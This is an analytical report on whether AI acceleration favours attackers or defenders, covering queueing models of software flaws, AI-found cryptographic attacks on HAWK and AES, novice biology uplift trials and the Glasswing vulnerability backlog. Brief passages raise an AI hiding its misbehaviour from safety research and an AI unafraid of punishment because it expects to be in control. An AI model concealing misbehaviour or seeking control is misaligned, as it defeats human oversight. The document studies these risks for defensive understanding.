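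In the example without AI, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, against 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times. The model then doubles the capabilities of both sides. Patching rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but the crowd now grows at 0.55, and the average becomes infinite. This happens because the few flaws that escape discovery for a very long time attract enormous crowds, although each flaw is still exploited a finite number of times. The large improvement in patching doesn't help because the bottleneck has moved from patching to discovery.

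This result depends on what "doubling" includes. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract others but not the rate at which they finish and leave. If both rates doubled, their formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. In another version of their model, interest in a flaw fades, so the crowd of attackers cannot grow forever. Speeding up both sides equally can therefore help either one, depending on which steps get faster. The finding that defenders should balance their effort depends less on these assumptions. For a fixed total of discovery and patching capacity, exploits are lowest when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate, however the crowd behaves.

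### A sharp threshold

The formula *E* = λ − μ stops working when maintainers can patch at least as many flaws as arrive, because the backlog then sometimes empties and they run out of work. Solving the queueing model for this case as well, with 5 arrivals a day, gives approximately these results:

| Patching capacity per day | Exploited per day | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 11 |
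| 4 | 1 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

Cutting capacity by a third, from 6 to 4, multiplies the number of exploited flaws by ten. Above the threshold, maintainers can clear the backlog after a busy week, but below it they never catch up, and attackers eventually exploit every flaw left unpatched. An institution that has coped well for years may therefore have little warning before a modest rise in workload overwhelms it. For the same reason, a modest increase in capacity could help a lot.

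Very long patching delays are more common than the simple model assumes. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* checked this against 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The usual exponential curve fitted the delays badly because they had a "heavy tail", meaning that the share of flaws still open falls only slowly as time passes.

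Patching delays with the same average can leave very different numbers of flaws open for a long time. Suppose maintainers take 30 days on average to patch a flaw. If the delays follow an exponential curve, about one flaw in 190,000 is still open after a year. If they have a heavy tail, in the middle of the range the paper reports, about one in 220 is still open. An attacker needs only one open flaw, so the average delay could greatly understate the danger. The paper also proves that heavy-tailed delays make the backlog slow to recover, so a bad period can still affect it long afterwards. The data do not include how long users took to install each patch, and many users remain exposed until they install it.

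### What if the flaws run out?

In the queueing model, new flaws arrive forever at a steady rate. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, made nearly the opposite assumption. In their model a program contains a fixed number of flaws, *N*, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not found. If each side puts in enough effort to find *x* flaws, where *x* is no greater than *N*, the attacker can expect to have

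*x* × (*N* − *x*) ÷ *N*

usable flaws. For a program with 10 flaws, that is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Equal acceleration first helps the attacker, because two people who each find a few flaws rarely find the same ones. It later helps the defender, who eventually finds everything. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula suggests.

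This model makes finding flaws the bottleneck and assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, whereas the queueing model makes patching the bottleneck. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) combines the two by giving each computer system a stock of undiscovered flaws that new code keeps refilling. AI that searches faster drains the stock and sends maintainers a surge of reports. The surge ends when the old flaws run out, and the workload then depends on how fast people introduce new ones. So a fourfold increase in searching brings a lasting fourfold increase in reports only if people also create flaws four times as fast. But until maintainers clear the backlog from the surge, attackers can exploit the flaws that are still unpatched.

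### What the queue leaves out

The queueing model treats all flaws as equally severe. If only one in ten were dangerous, maintainers who could patch 2.5 of every 5 flaws would have more than enough time for the dangerous ones, as long as they could identify them. But in Faghani's model, staff judge severity less accurately once reports exceed their capacity to assess them, and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones.

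Developers can leave fewer flaws to repair by writing better code or removing old software. They can also separate systems so that a break-in at one does not spread. Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. A measure of how far break-ins spread fell from 0.84 to 0.79 when the links between systems became 60% weaker, to 0.59 when repair capacity doubled, and to 0.55 with both changes. Doubling repair capacity therefore helped more than weakening the links, although the paper's abstract suggests that separation can work better than faster repair.

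**Flexible effort.** The three AI cases assume a fixed patching capacity, but an institution can move staff to where the backlog is growing. In other simulations from the queueing paper, a program that learned when to increase patching reduced successful exploits by up to 55% compared with fixed effort.

**Deterrence.** Attackers in the model exploit every flaw they reach first. Real criminals may hold back if they expect the police to identify them later, so even an investigation that would finish after the crime can deter it. The fear of punishment would matter less to someone who expected to die in the attack, or to an AI that expected to be in control afterwards.

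**Harms that cannot be undone.** The model counts attacks per day and assumes society recovers from each one. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 exploited flaws leads to an irreversible disaster (this number is also invented). At the exploitation rates derived above, the chance of such a disaster within 100 days is about 22% without AI, 63% when both sides are four times faster, and 83% when only the attack side is. Speeding up both sides equally doesn't make any one flaw more dangerous, but the disaster is likely to come sooner because more flaws are exploited each day.

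The exception is a danger that will end after a certain amount of progress, such as the replacement of all the old software. Equal acceleration also makes that danger end sooner, so the same number of flaws passes through the queue and the total risk is unchanged. Even then, people would have less time to learn from their mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid progress will force several decisions that are hard to reverse, with too little time for the trial and error that institutions usually rely on to improve.

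### False claims spread by themselves

The queue is a poor model of disinformation, because a false claim does not disappear once it has deceived someone. That person may pass it on, as with a disease. Alyami, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking*, accordingly borrow from epidemiology. Leaving out random fluctuations, their threshold is a reproduction number, the average number of people to whom each spreader passes the rumour at the start:

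*R* = β*N* ÷ (γ + ρ)

Here β measures how easily the rumour passes between people and *N* is the size of the population. Spreaders lose interest at rate γ and become sceptical at rate ρ. The rumour grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below.

A fact-checking team could therefore handle every claim it received and still fail, if each claim had already spread too far. Delay also does more harm than it does in a queue. If the number of people sharing a claim doubles every two hours, eight times as many people are sharing it when a correction comes six hours late, and 64 times as many when it comes twelve hours late. The rumour model is of little use for studying this harm, because the delay in the model slows the spread of the rumour itself, and its fact-checking applies only to people who have already stopped sharing, so faster fact-checking would not change *R*.

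Corrections have an advantage over software patches, however, because anyone can write a correction. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts as a possible source of rapid corrections, since delay substantially weakens the platform's official notes. More people write corrections when a falsehood is popular, whereas a software project doesn't get more maintainers when it has more flaws. Even so, a correction can't always undo what people did while they believed the claim. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon in May 2023, which coincided with a brief market movement before official denials took hold.

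### Hidden plots

Queueing theory applies better to covert planning, but it needs one important change because the authorities have to find a plot before they can deal with it. Kaplan's *Terror Queues* (2010) models undercover agents who look for terrorist plots. In the model, every plot either ends in an attack or is stopped by the authorities, so attacks and stopped plots must add up to the number of plots begun, just as patched and exploited flaws add up to arrivals.

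In his main example, terrorists begin 100 plots a year and take a year on average to carry one out. There are 30 agents, and an agent who has found a plot spends three months on it before it is stopped. The agents stop 60% of the plots. His equations also show what would happen if AI made the terrorists four times as fast, so that a plot took only three months:

| Change | Plots stopped |
|---|---|
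| None | 60% |
| Terrorists four times faster | 35% |
| Terrorists faster, and agents four times faster at stopping plots they have found | 41% |
| Terrorists faster, and agents four times faster at finding plots | 60% |
| Terrorists faster, and agents four times faster at both | 72% |

Finding plots is the bottleneck here, so helping agents with the later work makes little difference. When AI speeds up every step on both sides, the agents do better than they did without it, because there are still only 100 plots a year and each takes up less of an agent's time. If AI also made plots so easy to begin that terrorists began 400 a year, the agents would again stop 60%, but attacks would rise from 40 a year to 160. Equal acceleration is therefore much less dangerous if AI only speeds up plots that would have happened anyway than if it also increases their number.

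In this example, Kaplan assumes agents never follow false leads. He drops that assumption in a later version because agents make mistakes and terrorists deliberately spread false information. False leads use up agents' time, just as false reports of software flaws use up experts' time. AI that produced convincing decoys could therefore help terrorists succeed more often without speeding up any of their real plots.

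## How much does AI speed up research?

So far AI has sped up research done by thought and computation much more than research that depends on experiments, trials or factories. Someone trying to break a code can do all the research on a computer, but making a drug or a weapon also requires a laboratory. Many projects need both kinds of research. For example, a drug company may find a promising molecule by computation and then spend years testing it on patients.

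### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can often check a finished proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026, researchers at Google had used AI to solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and researchers at OpenAI had used it to settle another, the unit distance conjecture. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed.

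*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most in mathematical papers were resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent rate is about 16 times the old record. That pace may not last, because AI may be running out of problems that happened to be within its reach.

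### How Claude weakened HAWK

Cryptography is the branch of mathematics with the most obvious use for an attacker. A digital signature scheme, for example, lets a browser check that a website belongs to a bank. Quantum computers could one day break most of the signature schemes in use, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose replacements. One candidate, HAWK, signs quickly and produces short signatures. It survived two years of expert review, and NIST advanced it to the third round of the competition in May 2026.

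HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. It starts with a highly structured lattice and disguises it, and an attacker has to recognise that the original and disguised lattices are the same shape. Researchers already knew that certain hidden symmetries would help an attacker, and *Hawk* (Pulles, 2025), a talk at a NIST conference, had discussed how they weaken a key. But nobody had shown whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

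Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found an attack. Several copies of the model worked together with access to published papers and mathematical software. The one researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies explored the idea that eventually worked. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was sound. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

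Anthropic says the result halves HAWK's effective key size, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. The table gives the estimated number of computing steps needed to recover a secret key. The figures for the two larger versions come from the technical paper on the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026).

| Version | Steps before | Steps after | Reduction |
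|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> | 67 million-fold |
| HAWK-512 | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> | 4.4 trillion-fold |
| HAWK-1024 | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>31</sup>-fold |

The attack does slightly less damage than "halving" suggests, since HAWK-1024 is still harder to break after the attack than HAWK-512 was before it. Anthropic's program can recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on one large server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remain impractical to break, and a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten million years to break HAWK-512.

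Comparing Claude's 60 hours with the two-year review overstates how much AI sped up the research, because experts also worked on other things during the review and Claude built on what they had published. Daan van Gent, one of the researchers whose work it used, thinks that only one modest step was missing, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. A person reached similar results later that week.

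Other cryptographers were more impressed. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) quotes a message from rival researchers who had published their own attacks on HAWK. They called this a historic moment and concluded that humans are slower than AI. Both views can be right, since Claude may have taken only a small step but took it before the specialists did, while working for a non-specialist.

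### Why HAWK's designers could respond in a day

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter, a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, about 17 hours after the announcement. But Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had known about it for at least four weeks.

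Even four weeks is quick, mainly because nobody was using HAWK yet. The designers had no customers to warn and no software to replace, so the last step of the response chain, spreading the remedy, was unnecessary. The decision to withdraw HAWK was also fairly easy, because it can still be secure with larger keys but would then be too inefficient to compete with other candidates. A few people could make that decision without asking a government or a company.

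If banks and browsers had already adopted HAWK, they would have had to move to another scheme, and any that delayed would have remained exposed. They would have had some time, because HAWK's larger versions are still impractical to break, but a more complete attack would have left them much less. NIST's review is meant to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme, as happened here.

The designers also benefited because the attacker meant well. Anthropic had the attack by June at the latest. If the person who reached similar results did so in the week of the announcement, an attacker who kept the discovery secret would have been the only one to know about it for about a month.

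### Checking can take longer than finding

Anthropic also asked Claude to attack AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full cipher scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. Claude made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack remains completely impractical. Claude found the method in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Neither researcher was a cryptography expert, so specialists might have been quicker.

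The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone could run it on the smallest version of HAWK and see whether it produced the key. This difference in how easily results can be checked often favours attackers. A criminal who breaks into one bank account knows that the method works, while the bank still has to find out why it worked and which other accounts are exposed. Anthropic expects human researchers to become a bottleneck in cryptography as AI produces more results for them to check.

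AI can also speed up the checking. In June 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, four researchers proposed a different attack that would have broken HAWK far more thoroughly if several plausible assumptions held. Saarinen built the attack in two days with help from AI models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. He found that one assumption failed. A quantity that determines how many guesses the attack needs grew about 360-fold when he doubled the problem size, far too fast for the attack to work as claimed. He published his analysis ten days after the original paper.

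### Has AI sped up AI research?

Speeding up AI research could matter more than speeding up any other field, because a large gain would produce better AI systems for all other research. Much of AI research is writing software, which AI already does quickly. Saarinen estimates that programming three new cryptographic schemes would have taken him and his colleagues five times as long without AI. At Google, AI agents and developers completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

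These gains are smaller across a whole research project. If programming took a quarter of the project's time and AI made it five times faster, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Researchers also have to choose what to try, wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, and decide what the results mean.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

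A month later, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Google released four of these models between 13 October and 18 November. AI now helps researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. Agents also control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). But Kavukcuoglu did not say that this process runs by itself.

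The two accounts could both be true. AI could be responsible for much of the progress without making progress faster than before, if the remaining problems are harder or if AI does work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do. Four releases in five weeks show how fast Google can turn its research into products, not how fast the research advances. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because it addresses that question directly, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining why the new models were good.

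### How to measure a speed-up

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes, but this is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024 and 75% by 2026. At DeepMind, AI made 91.3% of code changes by September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. DeepMind nevertheless found no significant acceleration.

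According to the same article, 11.9% of the requests to add code were "fully autonomous", meaning that people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% could include anything from a short third instruction to a person rewriting the core of the program, so this figure does not show how much time people saved either.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of measures. They divide AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most existing tests cover software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI chooses ideas. A high score may also not mean faster work, because staff have to fit the AI into their routines and correct its mistakes.

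Chan and colleagues propose several ways to measure how much AI speeds up research, and recommend using several together because each can mislead. Randomised trials that compare people with AI give strong evidence but take a lot of effort. Staff surveys are easier but rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Companies could also record how researchers divide their time, how many researchers they employ, and how much of their research budget goes on computers rather than people. If a company kept up its pace with far fewer researchers, AI would probably be doing much of the work.

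They also want companies to measure whether AI helps safety research as much as it helps research into new capabilities. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure, especially if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. Another proposed measure is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap could widen if automated researchers produce more experiments and code while the company employs fewer people to review them. AI tools could narrow it by doing some of the checking.

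### Could a century of progress take a decade?

The research organisation Forethought predicts a much larger acceleration once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which it expects within two decades. According to its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of AI labour available at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. This is because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and the models become ten times as efficient.

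The essay assumes that doubling research effort would less than double progress, because discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working at the same time may duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, it calculates that compressing a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. It rounds this up to 1,000, then multiplies by ten because physical experiments and equipment would slow research, giving a 10,000-fold increase over the decade, or about 2.5-fold a year.

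| | Growth in research effort per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative projection for AI | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive projection for AI | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Both projections start when AI matches human researchers. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing, and AI does not set off a cycle in which each generation designs a much better successor. The aggressive one includes such a cycle, which Forethought considers about as likely as not. DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration doesn't refute either projection, since AI does not yet match human researchers.

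The weakest part of the calculation is the allowance for physical work. The conservative projection exceeds the requirement a thousandfold, so it would still meet it even with large errors in the growth rates, but extra thinking cannot replace a necessary experiment. If such experiments took up a fifth of all research and could not be sped up, research could never become more than five times as fast. Forethought replies that AI could design far better experiments, get more from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. People could also build more laboratories and run more experiments in parallel.

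Forethought also measures average progress across all fields. A century's worth of progress could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation, while medicine hardly advanced. That would still change the world, but it would help an attacker only if the attack depended on one of the faster fields.

### Where current models still fall short

Results in mathematics may make AI look better at research than it is, because most research has no automatic way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

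On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to judge its own progress. In the AES project, Claude similarly responded at first that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, then kept looking for easy ones. It found the new method only after a researcher repeatedly told it to aim higher. The encouragement took only a few sentences, so an attacker could easily overcome this particular weakness.

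### Laboratories and clinical trials

AI sometimes speeds up laboratory science by making an experiment unnecessary. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Forethought estimates that determining them by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. Researchers may get an idea for a drug from a predicted structure, but they still have to make the drug and test whether it is safe.

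Testing a drug on patients is much harder to shorten, because researchers have to wait to see how the patients respond. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a large final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

Scientists report fairly modest time savings from AI. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 40 hours, that means doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

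### Does AI help novices make weapons?

Weapons research ranges from software, which AI can write and test, to biological weapons, which require laboratory skill. Much of the concern about biology is that AI might give novices knowledge that only experts used to have. Two studies published in 2026 suggest that how much AI helps novices depends on whether they are answering questions or doing laboratory work.

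*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on difficult computer-based biology problems. Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole procedure, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times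 as likely, but the plausible effects ranged from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

The trial therefore does not show that AI was useless, and it could not have detected a small but important benefit. The participants used models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably more capable. They also worked for a limited time, while a determined group could keep practising or recruit someone with experience. Still, the contrast between the two studies fits the wider pattern. AI gave novices answers much faster than it gave them practical skill. A group that must learn by repeated experiment needs time, equipment and supplies, which give others more chances to notice.

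## What happened when AI found software flaws faster than people could fix them?

AI can search for software flaws without a laboratory, but people still have to check and fix what it finds. The best-measured case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations early access to the Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes figures for most of the steps after the search.

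### From discovery to an installed patch

After Claude finds a flaw, such as the one in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge a bank's certificate, one of six outside security firms normally triggers it again independently and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it yet, the software's maintainers receive a private report. They decide whether they agree, write a patch and release a new version. Everyone who uses the software then has to install that version.

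Some maintainers prefer to receive findings immediately, so Anthropic skips the outside check for them. The totals below come from Anthropic's May update and its dashboard. The May figures for reported and patched flaws are given as a mailing list post recorded them.

| Step | Who does it | By 22 May 2026 | By 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reproduced and checked | Mostly outside security firms | 1,752 (only those Claude rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
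| Reported | The firms or Anthropic | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | Maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | Users | Not counted | Not counted |

Between the two dates, the totals grew by about 91 possible flaws a day, 21 reports a day and 3 patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500.

Checking and patching were both bottlenecks. Most findings never reached a maintainer because people had not checked them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Most of the flaws that did reach a maintainer also remained unpatched, so more checking alone would mainly have moved the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

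### The first backlog

By 22 May, people had checked 1,752 of the findings that Claude rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% were of high or critical severity. Anthropic estimated that maintainers had received reports of 530 high or critical flaws and patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had been patched, so it leaves out the ones taking longest.

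Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still recent, and its policy normally allows 90 days before it makes a flaw public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches. And the reports added work for people who already had too much.

The November figures make the first reason less convincing, because by then every report from before 22 May was more than five months old, well past the 90-day window. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those 1,596 early reports, they would cover only 39% of them. Some of the rest may have been false alarms, duplicates or flaws that maintainers fixed quietly.

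### Did maintainers fix 217 flaws or 629?

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gave a much harsher assessment. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, with another 1,654 marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Since early September, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number marked fixed by just 15.

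The figure of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and the 629 comes from the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, compares the two and argues that VulnCheck's choice makes the record look worse than it is. The choice affects the trend even more. The dashboard already showed 421 patches when VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity examined it in September (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). It then gained 208 patches while the ledger gained 15, so repair was slow but had not stopped.

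VulnCheck also seems to misread the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic had yet to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. These duplicates still made extra work for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October, yet the dashboard counted only 3,225 in November, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

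VulnCheck's worry about delay is reasonable all the same. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them about the problem.

The two sides also disagree about accuracy. Anthropic's dashboard lists the share of real flaws as 94.2%, which VulnCheck finds hard to reconcile with the many duplicates and withdrawals. KIberblick replies that the rate covers only the findings outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. The rate therefore shows that Claude rarely reports a flaw that doesn't exist, but not how many separate flaws are worth fixing.

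These totals exclude flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. By May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and some were releasing patches much faster than before. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The public record covers only open-source software, where repair depends most on volunteers, so it probably understates how much repair Glasswing has led to overall.

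### How many of the flaws mattered?

Claude tends to overrate the severity of software flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

On 5 November, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations, received 45 reports from a scan they had requested from Anthropic's automated service, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg (Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). They judged that five of the reports described real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, which make software misbehave but give an attacker nothing useful. Three did not describe bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

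VulnCheck had cited an earlier, partial count, in which 19 of the first 34 reports were not vulnerabilities. The final count makes Claude look worse at judging what is a security problem but better at finding faults, since 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. By 18 November it had assessed every report and addressed all but 11 of the bugs. That is fast, but Stenberg thinks curl may leave the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

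At curl, the discovery of flaws has outpaced people's ability to assess them more than their ability to fix them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), talk slides from October, Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. A well-written report of a harmless bug can take longer to dismiss than an obvious fake. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that invented reports had almost vanished since the spring, and that the harder problem was now the large volume of good reports.

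Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws so far. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, but evidence that attackers had exploited them in only two cases. One was a critical flaw in the publishing system Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Most of the flaws may have been unattractive to attackers, users may have installed the patches in time, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also keeps most of its unpatched findings private, so the 442 entries are weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker found those flaws too.

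Many of the flaws AI finds look serious. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a Google study in which half of them allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on someone else's computer. But in July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). AI seems to have found flaws faster than people could check or fix them, but there is little evidence yet that attackers have benefited much from the backlog.

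### Why companies fixed their own code faster

Organisations that searched their own software had much better results. Mozilla's Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in the browser. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of them were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

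The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws, but no human team could have found so many so quickly. An attacker could not necessarily have used each flaw alone, because Firefox has several layers of protection and attackers usually have to combine flaws to get through them. Mozilla treats any serious-looking flaw as potentially exploitable instead of spending time proving that it is.

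Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Open-source projects patched roughly three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic did not give the number of businesses, the severity of the flaws or how many remained unpatched. Anthropic says the rates differ because businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside.

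Mozilla's account shows why this helps. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla had built a system that tested whether each suspected flaw was real, removed duplicates and passed the rest to engineers who knew the code. Those engineers could complain to the people running the search, who then adjusted it. Mozilla also decides when to release a new version of Firefox, and most copies update themselves.

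When one organisation both searches for flaws and fixes them, it has a reason to slow the search or hire more people if the backlog grows. AI did not remove the work at Mozilla, where staff worked long days for months, but Mozilla could assign people to it. An open-source project may have no staff to assign, and an outsider can send it a hundred reports and leave the project to read them.

Outsiders can also do some of the work of fixing flaws. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and its employees wrote several dozen changes to curl's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for this cooperation, which helped the project fix more flaws at a higher rate than ever before. The software company Red Hat's Lightwell project had remediated 400 open-source flaws by October, according to Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s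 Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

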